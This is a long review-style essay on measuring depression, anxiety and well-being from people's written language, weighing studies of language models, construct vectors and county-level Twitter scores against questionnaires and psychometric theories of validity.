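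The limit they used was too low. They compared the correlation of .85 with the harmony scale's reliability, but the limit is the square root of the reliability. A scale with a retest reliability of .77 can correlate at up to .88 with a perfectly reliable measure, so a correlation above .77 isn't surprising. Another of their figures, the average correlation of .76 between single items, isn't the reliability of the total score. Five such items added together have a reliability of about .94, which puts the limit as high as .97. That higher limit is probably fairer, because people wrote their answers and filled in the scale in one sitting, while a retest weeks later also counts real changes in their lives as error.

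Collecting the text and the questionnaire answers in the same sitting can also raise the correlation. If someone is in a bad mood, both will be gloomier than usual. Their errors are then related, which breaks the formula's main assumption. The correlation of .85 was still a large advance for its time, but it didn't show that the remaining gap was only noise.

### Four ways of answering one question

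The well-being study left open whether the method would work for depression and anxiety, whether a model would remain accurate for people recruited later, and how much people need to write. Gu and colleagues designed their study to address these questions. Participants said whether they had been depressed, and separately whether they had been worried, in four formats: picking five words from a list, writing five words, writing five short phrases, and writing at least a paragraph.

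In August 2020 the researchers recruited the 963 people whose answers they used to fit the models, about half of them because they reported a diagnosis of depression or generalised anxiety. The researchers then froze the models and registered them publicly, along with a prediction that each would correlate above .50 with its rating scale. They recruited the 145 people for the final test 41 months after the first round. Because the models were already registered, the researchers could not pick, even unintentionally, the version that happened to suit those people.

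| Format | PHQ-9, fitting sample | PHQ-9, new sample | GAD-7, fitting sample | GAD-7, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick words | .73 | .72 | .67 | .75 |
| Write words | .68 | .69 | .67 | .65 |
| Write phrases | .69 | .72 | .62 | .66 |
| Write a paragraph | .69 | .66 | .59 | .63 |

Gu and colleagues also used a second depression scale, the CES-D, and a worry questionnaire, the PSWQ. Across all four scales, the correlations in the new sample ranged from .60 to .79 and were on average .02 higher than the cross-validated correlations in the fitting sample. Models of this kind usually lose accuracy on new people, so this is good evidence that the method holds up for online volunteers answering the same questions. The results don't reliably show which format is best, because with 145 people, the paragraph format's correlation of .66 with the PHQ-9 is compatible with a true value anywhere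 from about .56 to .74.

Combining all eight answers raised the correlation with the PHQ-9 to .78 in the fitting sample. Two-week retest reliability was .76 for the combined language score and .85 for the PHQ-9, which puts the ceiling on their correlation at √(.76 × .85) = .80. By this estimate, the language score is already close to the ceiling. But the retest figures again count real change over the two weeks as error, so the ceiling for answers given in one sitting must be higher.

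The order of the questions may also have helped. Everybody wrote about their mood before filling in the scales, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the writing could have influenced the answers. The diary experiment by Onysk and Huys supports this concern, as a few minutes of gloomy writing slightly raised people's ratings of their depressed mood.

More data of the same kind seems unlikely to improve accuracy much. The word-picking models were close to their best with about 100 people, and the models for written answers came within .05 of their final accuracy with 500. Further training the language model itself on more than 15,000 answers about mental health brought no significant gain.

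In the new sample, paragraphs agreed least with the rating scales but tended to track people's reports of mental-health sick leave and healthcare visits better than the other formats did. Gu and colleagues report that the paragraph scores matched or beat the rating scales in 9 of 12 of these comparisons. But that count includes anxiety and worry scores computed from answers about depression. When each question is paired with its own scales, the paragraphs match or beat them in only 5 of 12. Most people reported no leave or visits, so small differences between these correlations mean little.

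### When the text is a story

All of these people were answering a direct question about their mood, which accounts for much of the accuracy. Scores from text written for other purposes are less accurate. Gu and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 people in which Facebook posts predicted depression scores with a correlation of only .39.

Ma, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Narrative Evaluation Outperforms Lexical Features for Mental Health*, compared three ways of scoring 830 Chinese texts by people aged 9 to 50 who had spent 20 to 30 minutes writing about an emotionally significant experience. They counted words with a Chinese version of LIWC, used embeddings to measure how similar neighbouring sentences were, and prompted GPT-4o to rate each story as a whole. GPT-4o rated the story's structure, such as whether it sets a scene and reaches a resolution, and clinical matters such as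 distress and biased thinking.

GPT-4o's ratings explained about 30 per cent of the variation in depression scores and word counts explained 21 per cent, while the embedding measures explained none. Ma and colleagues conclude that the way people organise a story reveals more than their vocabulary. But they tested only a few measures of coherence derived from the embeddings, so their result doesn't show that embeddings in general are uninformative. Gu and colleagues fitted a model to the full embeddings.

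The bigger problem is that age and gender alone explained 31 per cent, and adding every text measure raised this only to 33. The texts came from six projects whose participants differed in age and level of illness, so age partly predicts which project a person was in. The ratings helped more with trauma, where they separated levels of severity with an AUC of .69, against .57 for age and gender (.5 is chance). It's unclear how much of GPT-4o's advantage comes from the organisation of the story, because the best single predictor of depression was the rating for biased thinking, and the researchers did not test the structural ratings separately from the clinical ones.

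Other groups are trying formats between a direct answer and a story. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 people recorded a free-form audio diary of about a minute every day for two weeks, and six language models scored a wide range of symptoms from the recordings.

### Choosing the next question

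Writing takes longer than ticking, so a language-based test has to make each question count. Adaptive testing, long familiar in education, does this by choosing each question in the light of the earlier answers. It relies on item response theory, which models how likely a person with a given level of a trait θ is to say yes to a question:

$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}},\qquad I(\theta)=\alpha^2P(\theta)\,\big(1-P(\theta)\big)$$

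β is the level at which half of people say yes, and α is how sharply the question separates people on either side of it. $I$ is how much the answer tells the tester. With α = 2 and β = 0, a question gives $I$ = 1 for somebody at θ = 0. For somebody much more severely ill, at θ = 2, nearly everyone would say yes, and $I$ falls to .07. The test starts with a guess at θ, asks the most informative question for that level, updates the guess and repeats until the estimate settles.

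An earlier version of the language-based test assessed one condition at a time. *MAQUA* (Varadarajan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to ten, including depression, PTSD and alcohol use. A model fitted to embeddings scores each written answer for every condition, and the researchers divided the scores into four levels so they could apply item response theory. They found two underlying dimensions, one for emotional distress and one for substance use and eating problems. The method picks the question that most reduces the joint uncertainty about both.

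To test the adaptive method, they had 515 people with mental-health diagnoses answer 48 open questions, mostly with descriptive words, and complete ten rating scales. They then replayed the recorded answers in different orders. After eight adaptively chosen questions, the depression score correlated with the PHQ-9 at .74, compared with .64 after eight random ones. The correlation settled after 12 questions, compared with 42 in random order, and ended at .78 either way. GPT-4, prompted to choose the questions and estimate the scores, reached only .61 for depression after all 48. It did much better than the adaptive method on alcohol use (.54 against .31) and eating disorders (.47 against .26).

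The eating-disorder score settled after seven questions, when its correlation with the matching scale was only about .22, which shows that a score can settle without being accurate. Twelve open questions also take longer to answer than the PHQ-9. Adaptive testing therefore saves time only for someone who already wants written answers or wants to cover many conditions at once. No participant took the test in adaptive order, so the study can't show whether answers would change when each question depends on earlier answers.

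### The objection from agreement, and a different yardstick

Nearly all of this evidence comes from testing how well a language score agrees with a questionnaire. Such a test can't show that the language score is better, only that it matches the questionnaire, which is quicker to use. A man in severe mental pain who sleeps, eats and concentrates normally may get a low score on the PHQ-9. A language score that reflected his pain would be higher, but the difference would count as an error. A model fitted to the PHQ-9 will also tend to give little weight to whatever the PHQ-9 leaves out.

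Kjell and colleagues accept this, and Oscar Kjell also co-authored the critique by Plank and colleagues. The 2022 paper on well-being says it does not establish which of the two measures is more valid, and the 2023 review argues that validation has to go beyond convergence with rating scales.

Proponents reply by comparing both measures with something other than a questionnaire. The 2023 review cites a study of 181 people in which language scores for harmony in life correlated with cooperative behaviour at .18, while the harmony rating scale showed no significant link. That correlation is weak and dates from before transformers. *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales* (2026) instead reports an experiment in which researchers changed people's feelings and tested which measure detected the change. Because the researchers caused the change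 themselves, they don't need a questionnaire to confirm it.

For illness, the main alternative is a best-estimate assessment, in which several experts study everything known about a person over time and combine their judgements, so the result doesn't depend on a single interview or questionnaire. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest test of this kind. It replaced the diagnosis with a five-point judgement of how much support a person needs, from "no support needed" to "potential crisis".

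The researchers fitted a model to ratings of 600 people, made mostly by psychology graduate students who had seen written answers and a few demographic details. The final version used three short texts, about mental health, suicidal thoughts and medical history, and a few words describing depression. People took a median of just under five minutes to complete all four. After registering the model, the researchers tested it on 212 other people. Two or three experienced psychotherapists had rated each person from ten weeks of data, including the texts, rating scales and clinical information.

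The model's scores correlated with the therapists' average rating at r = .82. Wiebel and colleagues corrected for disagreement among the therapists, using their inter-rater reliability of .73, and obtained .82/√.73 = .96, which they call an upper bound. This is too high, because .73 is the reliability of a single therapist's ratings. The average of two therapists' ratings has a reliability of about .84, and the average of three has a reliability of .89. With those figures, the corrected correlation is between .87 and .89.

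Wiebel and colleagues note that the model's .82 exceeds the .78 at which two therapists agreed with each other. But the .82 is agreement with an average, which is less noisy than one person's opinion. Against each therapist separately, the model reached .77 and .73, slightly below the therapists' agreement with each other. This is still a remarkable result, since the model had only five minutes of writing and the therapists had ten weeks of data.

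This doesn't show that the text is a better measure than the questionnaire. The PHQ-9 correlated with the therapists' average rating at .84, slightly higher than the model. The therapists had seen the PHQ-9 scores, which favours the questionnaire, but they had also read the texts, which favours the model. The model correlated at .87 and the PHQ-9 at .75 with the ratings of students who had read the texts but not seen the scales. Each measure does better with judges who have looked at it. A fairer comparison would use judges who had seen neither, such as clinicians who had only interviewed the person.

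Records of behaviour would avoid the problem, but they gave little support here. The model's scores correlated at .16 with the number of mental-health visits in the past three months and at .09, which is not significant, with sick days. Nine in ten people had taken no sick days, so there was little variation to predict. In an exploratory analysis, adding the language scores to the starting questionnaire scores improved the prediction of symptoms ten weeks later. That is encouraging, but a second measurement of the same state usually improves prediction because combining two noisy measurements reduces error.

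One finding suggests that people don't always bring up what matters most when asked an open question. When Wiebel and colleagues used only answers to the general question "How is your mental health?", the scores correlated at .46 with a suicidality scale. Adding answers to a direct question about suicidal thoughts and to the other two questions raised the correlation to .62. People often don't volunteer such thoughts, so a language-based assessment has to ask about them, as a questionnaire does.

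## The case that predicting a questionnaire is not measuring a state

A model can reproduce people's questionnaire scores closely without measuring the state behind them. Plank and colleagues make this argument in a 2026 working manuscript, which still opens with a list of unfinished tasks, so its numbers may change. They accept that language scores correlate well with rating scales. But they worry that a supervised model can reach those correlations partly by picking up signs of a person's gender, income or schooling, and that researchers' usual checks don't reveal this.

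### Validity as causation

The objection depends on a strict idea of measurement. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer qualifies because warmer air makes its reading rise.

This definition doesn't depend on correlation. Two examples in Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, show why. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning correlate almost perfectly, since both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance, but a microphone doesn't measure light. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but bathroom scales don't measure height. That correlation is slightly higher than the .78 between Gu and colleagues' combined language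 score and the PHQ-9.

Psychologists often validate a measure by a pattern of correlations instead of a single one. Borsboom objects that many different things fit any pattern psychologists can currently specify. If intelligence is defined as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, years of schooling might fit the definition equally well. A language score may correlate strongly with a depression questionnaire, a little less with an anxiety questionnaire and weakly with visits to a doctor, but either depression or general unhappiness would produce that pattern.

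This view conflicts with the *Standards*, which treat validity as a property of an interpretation for a particular use. Borsboom replies with an invented test in which people only have to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation that the answers measure nothing is valid, even though the test plainly isn't. Borsboom therefore applies "valid" only to the test itself and calls the gathering of evidence "validation".

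The definition also requires that depression can cause answers. Borsboom contrasts measuring with indexing. Socioeconomic status, for example, is an index that researchers calculate from salary, education and neighbourhood, and it doesn't cause any of them. Depression might be similar if it is a name for symptoms that cause one another, with sleeplessness leading to exhaustion and exhaustion to poor concentration. A PHQ-9 total would then be an index too. Plank and colleagues list whether depression is like this among the questions they have yet to settle. If the total is an index, there is no hidden state for a model to miss, and a text score would be good to the extent that it matched the separate symptoms.

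### A depression scale with gender as an item

More women than men receive a diagnosis of depression, so a questionnaire that gave every woman two extra points might well predict diagnoses better than the same questionnaire without them. Plank and colleagues compare a supervised model to a scale like this, with gender as an item. A woman who recovered completely would keep her two points, and a man would score two points lower than a woman with the same symptoms. Depression doesn't cause gender, so the item measures nothing about depression even though it improves the prediction.

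A supervised model can acquire such an item without anyone intending it, because fitting favors whatever brings the estimate closer to the PHQ-9 score. The model would still pass the usual checks, since its correlation with the questionnaire would rise, its correlation with diagnoses might rise too, and a word cloud would still look sensible.

Selecting for prediction also favours a different kind of test, as Borsboom and colleagues pointed out in 2004. Suppose $k$ items each correlate at $r_c$ with some criterion and at $\bar r$ with one another. Their sum correlates with the criterion at

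$$R=\frac{k\,r_c}{\sqrt{k+k(k-1)\,\bar r}}$$

With four items and $r_c$ = .30, the sum correlates with the criterion at .53 if the items correlate at only .10 with one another, and at .40 if they correlate at .40. But the first set has an internal consistency of .31, compared with .73 for the second. Items that all reflect one state should correlate with one another, whereas prediction improves when the items reflect different things. Some psychologists see nothing wrong with combining such items. Slides from the Personality Project, a website on personality research, include the complaint that work like Borsboom's has "denigrated" simple prediction.

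Read literally, Borsboom's definition allows a valid test to respond to causes other than the state it measures, and the thesis treats biased items as a separate problem. A person's score on the questionnaire that gives women two extra points still rises when that person becomes depressed, so the questionnaire as a whole counts as valid, and so would a supervised model with the same flaw. The objection by Plank and colleagues makes more sense as a claim about contamination by other causes, which comes in degrees and which researchers can try to estimate.

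Construct vectors avoid the fitting step, but Plank and colleagues warn that they can be contaminated too. The embedding model learned from uncurated human writing and may have absorbed its stereotypes, so a text that reveals its writer is a woman could lie closer to statements about depression. A vector built from formal questionnaire items can also miss informal phrases such as "sewer slide", which some social media users write instead of "suicide" to get past content filters.

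### Seven tests on three kinds of text

Plank and colleagues propose seven kinds of evidence. The first four in the table are standard in psychology, and the other three deal with problems specific to language.

| Test | What counts as passing |
|---|---|
| Convergent validity | The score correlates with a rating scale for the same construct |
| Discriminant validity | It correlates less with scales for related constructs |
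| Criterion validity | It is related to outside facts, such as a diagnosis |
| Content validity | It covers every symptom |
| Ecological validity | It works on text people wrote for their own purposes |
| Domain generalisation | A model trained on one kind of text works on another about as well as a construct vector does |
| Representational interpretability | The direction a supervised model learns resembles the questionnaire-based vector |

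The argument relies mainly on testing domain generalisation, meaning whether a model stays accurate in a new setting. A model that has learned which communities depressed Reddit users tend to post in should lose most of its accuracy in a clinic, where that knowledge is useless, while a model that recognises despair should keep working. But the test catches only shortcuts that differ between settings. If women are more often depressed in every sample, a model that relies on signs of gender will still transfer. Plank and colleagues therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient.

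They applied these tests to texts from 1,181 people, using one embedding model for English and German. Five hundred were online volunteers who had written a paragraph about whether they had been depressed. Another 80 were Reddit users, whose posts averaged nearly 20,000 words per person. The remaining 601 were outpatients at a German university clinic who had answered seven intake questions about, for example, how their problems had developed and what else was causing them stress. Their answers averaged 84 words per person in total. The table gives the correlation between each text score and the person's depression questionnaire score. Ridge regression and partial least squares are the two supervised models.

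| Scoring rule | Symptom paragraphs | Reddit posts | Clinic intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain construct vector | .43 | .31 | .17 |
| Anchored construct vector | .64 | .36 | .14 |
| Ridge, trained on the same kind of text | .69 | .15 | .26 |
| Partial least squares, trained on the same kind of text | .68 | .26 | .27 |
| Ridge, trained on symptom paragraphs | – | .37 | .19 |
| Partial least squares, trained on symptom paragraphs | – | .39 | .14 |

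Plank and colleagues conclude that models trained on symptom paragraphs transferred without detectable loss, meaning that they did about as well on the other texts as construct vectors did. This is a low standard. On the intake texts, the vectors' correlations with depression scores were only .14 to .17, so a supervised model meets the standard with a correlation of .14, which accounts for 2 per cent of the variation in scores. On symptom paragraphs, the same models accounted for nearly half.

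Most of that fall probably comes from the texts. The symptom paragraphs were the easiest to score whatever the training data. Predictions from the ridge model trained on Reddit posts correlated at only .15 with the scores of Reddit users it hadn't seen, but at .44 on the symptom paragraphs. The ridge model trained on intake texts also did better on symptom paragraphs (.34) than on intake texts (.26). Even a model trained on hundreds of intake texts reached only .27 on that kind of text. An account of how a marriage ended or a job was lost may contain little evidence of how severe the writer's depression is this week.

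The intake texts were also in German and the symptom paragraphs in English, so the language differed as well as the setting. Plank and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effects of setting, question type and writing style. The Reddit sample is too small for fine distinctions, since a correlation of .37 among 80 people is compatible with a true value from about .16 to .55.

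### Two directions that nearly agree

A drop in accuracy could mean that a model relied on shortcuts or that people express depression differently in different settings, so Plank and colleagues also compared the directions. The partial-least-squares model trained on symptom paragraphs had a cosine of .66 with the anchored vector built from the BDI-II, a different questionnaire from the PHQ-9 these volunteers had filled in. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The models trained on Reddit posts or intake texts showed no such agreement with the anchored vector. On the symptom paragraphs, the scores from the two methods correlated at .95, so the methods are practically interchangeable for this kind of text.

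Plank and colleagues take this as evidence that the model comes close to measuring depression, but a simpler explanation would also fit. The volunteers were answering whether they had been depressed, so the model learned to tell people who said yes from people who said no. The anchored vector separates reports of symptoms from denials of them in much the same way, so the model and the vector should agree whether they reflect depression or only how bad the writer's news is. Comparing both with a direction built from unpleasant statements about other subjects, such as a flooded kitchen, would help separate these explanations, but Plank and colleagues didn't include one.

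Their content test has a similar gap. They took Reddit sentences that raters had marked as relevant or irrelevant to each of the 21 BDI-II symptoms, and checked whether similarity to the questionnaire items predicted the marks. It did for every symptom, but only modestly, with an average AUC of .68 (.5 is chance). Prediction was weakest for irritability (.57) and agitation (.59). But the raters counted a sentence as relevant whether the writer had the symptom or denied having it. The test therefore shows that the embeddings capture whether a sentence is about sleep, for example, but it doesn't show that they capture whether the writer sleeps badly.

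Evidence from outside the questionnaires would be more persuasive, because the vectors consist of BDI-II items and most of the comparisons are with the BDI-II or PHQ-9. Plank and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Their best independent criterion is the clinic's diagnosis, which a psychologist made in a structured interview. Patients with a primary depressive disorder scored higher than the others under three of the four methods. The largest gap, from partial least squares, was .54 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen depressed patient would outscore a randomly chosen other patient about 65 per cent of the time. For the anchored vector, the figure would be about 53 per cent, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant. None of the methods distinguished patients on sick leave from those able to work. Plank and colleagues still plan to test whether a language score adds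 anything to what a rating scale already predicts.

### Is it depression or distress?

With 500 people, the discriminant test detects very small differences, so passing it is weak evidence of discriminant validity. On the symptom paragraphs, the ridge model's score correlated at .69 with the PHQ-9 and .63 with the GAD-7, the anxiety questionnaire (*p* < .001 for the difference). The plain construct vector also passed, with correlations of .43 and .39.

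The two questionnaires correlated at .83, which limits how far apart the text score's correlations with them could be. If the text score were related to anxiety only through what the PHQ-9 measures, its correlation with the GAD-7 would be .69 × .83 = .57. The observed correlation was slightly higher, at .63, so the text score probably contains some information about anxiety that the PHQ-9 does not, although errors in the PHQ-9 could explain part of the difference.

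A clinician would want to know whether the score helps to tell a mainly depressed person from a mainly anxious one. If both questionnaires are put on the same scale, with $P$ for depression and $G$ for anxiety, the correlation between the text score $S$ and the gap between them is

$$r_{S,\,P-G}=\frac{r_{SP}-r_{SG}}{\sqrt{2-2\,r_{PG}}}=\frac{.69-.63}{\sqrt{.34}}\approx .10$$

The score therefore accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in whether people are more depressed than anxious. The PHQ-9 reaches only .29 on the same calculation, even though it is one of the two scores that make up the gap being predicted. A significant difference of .06 is evidence that the score doesn't measure only anxiety, but it is almost no help in deciding which of the two a person has.

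In the intake texts, the partial-least-squares score separated the scales more cleanly, but its correlations were much lower, at .23 with a depression scale, .12 with a stress scale and 0 with an anxiety scale. Those scales overlapped less than the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 did, which makes separation easier. Neither construct vector separated depression from anxiety or stress there. If supervised models mainly pick up correlated traits and vectors mainly capture the construct, the vectors should have done better.

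### Equal accuracy, unequal coverage

Low et al. show more directly how two equally accurate methods can differ in what they detect. They used conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteer counsellors help people by text message and then label the issues each conversation raised, such as self-harm, bullying or grief. For each of 13 issues, a model had to pick out the conversations with that label. Low et al. also tested the models on phrases that clinicians had unanimously rated as typical of each issue. For example, a model for eating problems should react to "anorexia" even if the word is rare in the conversations.

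| Method | Average AUC on conversations | Share of typical phrases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (LIWC), trained on 4,000 conversations | .82 | .77 |
| Embedding similarity to one typical phrase | .82 | .51 |
| Embedding similarity to many typical phrases | .82 | 1.00 |
| Prompting Gemma 7B, an open model from Google | .82 | .91 |

The four methods tie on the usual measure of accuracy, but one misses half of the most obvious expressions. The perfect score in the third row was guaranteed because Low et al. built that method from the phrases on the list. A method that flagged every phrase would also score 1.00, so the share of phrases detected is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy. Newer models did better on both measures. On Reddit posts, GPT-4o, since superseded, reached an AUC of .91 and detected 94 per cent of the phrases.

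In a second study, Low et al. predicted whether a conversation would end with a call to the emergency services. They compared 206 conversations that ended in such a call with 2,152 in which the person wanted to die but had no plan, means or time in mind. The model used embedding similarity to 49 known risk factors, plus counts of words and messages. It did almost as well with the first three quarters of a conversation as with all of it. Low et al. suggest that such a model could alert a supervisor sooner, although it predicts an event minutes ahead rather than weeks ahead.

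The feature ranking shows that a feature can be useful for prediction without measuring a person's psychological state. Talk of lethal means had the highest importance (5,107), followed by talk of drugs and overdoses (2,965) and the ratio of the texter's words to the counsellor's (1,951). Depressed mood scored 624 and hopelessness only 180. The word ratio may well help a supervisor, but how much somebody types isn't part of being suicidal, and it may depend on the counsellor. Talk of lethal means ranks high partly because the comparison group consisted of people without means. Counsellors also ask about suicidal thoughts, plans, means and timing in that order, so talk of the later topics may reflect how far the assessment has got as well as how ill the person is. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to what suicidal people feel, although Low et al. hope it can inform theories of suicide.

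Low et al. also describe a test that fits Borsboom's definition better than any correlation does. Researchers could randomly assign people to a relaxing task or one that makes them anxious, then ask them to write about how they feel. A valid anxiety score should be lower after the relaxing task. Onysk and Huys's diary experiment came close to this, but its instructions set the tone of the writing. Even a clean result would apply only to a few minutes of induced anxiety, and an anxiety disorder that has lasted for years may appear differently in language.

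### Three definitions of depression, three results

If the trouble comes from fitting a model to a questionnaire, researchers can try scoring answers without fitting one. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) tests this approach on 247 sets of answers, collected on two occasions from the 145 people in Gu and colleagues' final sample. The researchers defined depression in three ways, using opposed words such as "happy" and "sad", the items of the CES-D, and the items of an older questionnaire, the Zung scale. Each definition gave a separate line for scoring the answers.

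When people picked words from a list, the scores correlated at .77–.81 with the PHQ-9, after correction for the questionnaire's unreliability. With whole paragraphs, the lines built from questionnaire items reached .55–.59, and the line built from single words only .12. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging raised the correlations to .71–.76 for the item-based lines and .48 for the word-based one. The researchers chose all three lines on theoretical grounds, and all are meant to represent depression, so the spread shows that defining a construct in advance doesn't settle what the score responds to. Reliability, measured by comparing two halves of each answer, followed the same order, at .89 for picked words scored on the word-based line and .21 for paragraphs.

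The study also tested VADER, a word list that rates how pleasant or unpleasant a text is. For picked words, written words and short phrases, VADER correlated with the clinical scales about as well as the projections did. In those formats, an elaborate definition of depression adds almost nothing to a count of unpleasant words, as one would expect if the line mostly reflects how unpleasant the text is. On paragraphs, projection had higher correlations than VADER, by .22 and .28 for the two depression scales. However, the researchers compared VADER's single result with the best of several lines and ways of combining sentences, which favours projection. They also report each line's correlations only with scales for its own construct, so the results don't show whether the depression lines follow depression more closely than anxiety.

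### Looking for bias directly

Transfer tests are an indirect way to check whether a model's scores reflect gender or schooling. A more direct way is to compare men and women with the same questionnaire score and see whether the model scores one group higher. Plank and colleagues knew the gender of the volunteers and the patients, and the schooling of many patients, but they don't report such a comparison.

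Research on psychosis has gone further in testing language measures as psychological tests. Plank and colleagues credit the psychologist Alex Cohen with the argument that these measures have stayed out of clinics because their makers judge them by accuracy and rarely test them in this way. *Natural Language Processing and Psychosis* (Cohen, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) did so for a language-based measure of paranoia, using videos that patients had submitted. The review *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* describes the sample as 31 people with schizophrenia and 4 with bipolar disorder. The measure met the standards of most studies, since it was stable over a week, agreed with other measures of paranoia, and differed from measures of general negative feeling.

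The measure was more accurate for white and female patients than for Black and male ones. Cohen and colleagues traced part of the bias to whether people recorded their videos away from home, around strangers or alone. The study had only 35 patients, so the subgroups were small and the size of the gap is uncertain. But the bias is an example of the problem Plank and colleagues fear, that a measure can pass the standard tests while its scores depend partly on a person's circumstances.

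*Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* (2026) reports that researchers rarely examine the psychometric properties of these measures or compare them with one another. It proposes a simple baseline, the amount a person says, which changes with the severity of many mental illnesses. A complex measure that performs no better than a word count may not be worth using, and studies of depression could easily add the same comparison.

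### When prediction is enough

When the purpose is to find people at risk or assign patients to treatments, Plank and colleagues consider it legitimate and even desirable for a supervised model to use every signal that helps, including ones that don't reflect depression. A clinic deciding whom to interview first can reasonably use the fact that women are more often depressed. This approach requires a standardised setting with plenty of reliable data, because schooling, for example, may be related to depression differently in the next town.

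For comparing groups or settings, or for testing a theory, they recommend construct vectors, or a supervised model trained on direct answers about symptoms and checked against a vector. If a researcher compares depression in two towns using a model that treats poor grammar as a sign of illness, the town with worse schools will look more depressed even if its people feel the same. A vector may reduce that risk, but its accuracy is harder to defend than its meaning. On the clinic's intake texts, the two vectors explained only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in patients' depression scores. Asking people directly about their symptoms improved accuracy far more than the choice between a vector and a supervised model did.

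## The case for measuring populations rather than individuals

Language scores also have the fewest alternatives when researchers compare places, because most places have no recent questionnaire scores. Public-health researchers who favour population-level markers accept that language scores are noisy for any one person, but argue that an average over hundreds of people can still describe a county well, and can do so every week.

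### Where surveys run out

The largest American surveys measure mental health once a year, mostly in metropolitan areas and with single questions, and their figures can arrive years late, according to the outline of *Advancing Language-based Analyses of Social Media to Reliably Monitor Variation in Population*, a Stony Brook University project that the US National Institute of Mental Health funded from 2021 to 2025. If a county's main employer closes in March, such a survey can't show whether people there felt worse by May.

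Even weekly polling leaves a shortage of local data. In 2020 the polling company Gallup ran a panel on worry and sadness that collected about 4,600 answers a week. Mangalik, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Effects of Major Events through Discontinuity Forecasting of Population Anxiety*, report that this was 8.75 answers per county per week. The panel also has no answers from before March 2020 to compare with, because Gallup started it in response to COVID-19.

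*Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) lists as one of the main attractions of tweets that they are already on record. After a flood or a mass lay-off, researchers can go back and work out how people in the area were writing beforehand.

Averaging language scores across a population should reduce random error. Suppose a language score typically misjudges a person's PHQ-9 total by 5 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors of 200 people in a county are unrelated, the typical error of their average is 5/√200, or about 0.35 points. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that everyone in the county shares, however many people are included.

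### A billion tweets, county by county

The most developed example is a set of weekly depression and anxiety scores for American counties in 2019 and 2020, which a team led by the computer scientists Siddharth Mangalik and Andrew Schwartz published in 2024. The team computed the scores from weighted word lists, without language-model embeddings or prompting. Stony Brook Medicine's *Using AI and Social Media to Track Depression in Communities* (2024) presents the work as a new AI system, which could mislead readers into thinking the scores came from a language model.

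The team began with 2.7 billion tweets from 2.6 million users whose county they could identify from a tweet's coordinates or the location in the user's profile. They removed retweets, duplicates, tweets with links and tweets that were probably not in English, which left about a billion tweets from 2.2 million people in 1,418 counties.

Anyone who had posted at least three times in a week received a score for that week. Experts choose the words in LIWC's categories, but here a ridge regression had learned a weight for each word from earlier Facebook language. The team dropped common first names and words that people used at very different rates on Facebook and Twitter, since those words may have different meanings on the two sites. This cut the lists from 7,680 words to 5,469. If $x_{iw}$ is how often word $w$ occurs in person $i$'s tweets that week, relative to all their words, and $\beta_w$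 is its weight, the scores for the person and for county $c$ are

$$L_i=b+\sum_w \beta_w\,x_{iw},\qquad S_c=\frac{\sum_{i\in c}\psi_i L_i}{\sum_{i\in c}\psi_i}$$

Twitter users are younger and slightly better educated than other Americans, so the factor $\psi_i$ gives more weight to users from under-represented groups. The team had to estimate users' demographics from their tweets. The word weights $\beta_w$ are the same for everyone, although they may not work equally well for every racial group.

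Averaging tweets within each account before averaging accounts within a county matters because a few accounts write most of the tweets. In a county with five accounts, one might post 80 tweets that each score 4, while the other four each post five tweets that score 1. The average tweet would then score 3.4, but the average account would score 1.6. Kjell and colleagues cite a comparison across 27 county health outcomes, in which averaging over people instead of posts raised the average correlation between predicted and actual figures from .59 to .63.

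Finally, the team subtracted the 2019 averages from the 2020 scores so that seasonal swings wouldn't look like effects of the pandemic. A single year is a weak baseline, because anything unusual about 2019 becomes part of it.

### How the county scores performed

To measure reliability, the team randomly split each county's users for a given week into two halves. They then subtracted the difference between the halves' average depression scores, in standard deviations, from 1. Reliability exceeded .8 once a county had at least 50 users in a week and reached .9 with 200.

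These figures look like the correlations that psychologists usually report as reliability, but they are mostly a consequence of the number of users. When a researcher splits $n$ people at random, chance alone produces an average gap of about 1.6/√n standard deviations, so

$$R\approx 1-\frac{1.6}{\sqrt n}$$

This gives .77 for 50 users and .89 for 200. The formula applies to any trait, so it shows that 200 people are enough for a fairly stable average, but not whether that average reflects depression. For Gallup's 8.75 answers per county and week, the formula gives about .46. The language scores are more reliable than the survey because they cover more people, but a single Twitter user's score may still be much less accurate than a single survey answer.

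Only 366 counties, about one in eight, ever had at least 200 users in a week, and 725 had at least 50. To avoid losing rural areas, the team merged each state's smaller counties into "super-counties", whose scores can't show how any one of those counties is doing.

The team compared the national weekly scores with Gallup's answers. Depression scores correlated with reported sadness at .34, and anxiety scores with reported worry at .67. The panel ran for only 22 weeks, so a correlation of .34 is compatible with a true value from about −.1 to .67, and .67 with about .35 to .85. The evidence is therefore much better for anxiety than for depression. Agreement was weaker for single counties and weeks, where the scores are supposed to fill a gap, though it remained statistically significant. The team suggests that county scores may pick up local conditions that national trends hide, but this is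 hard to check with so few survey answers per county.

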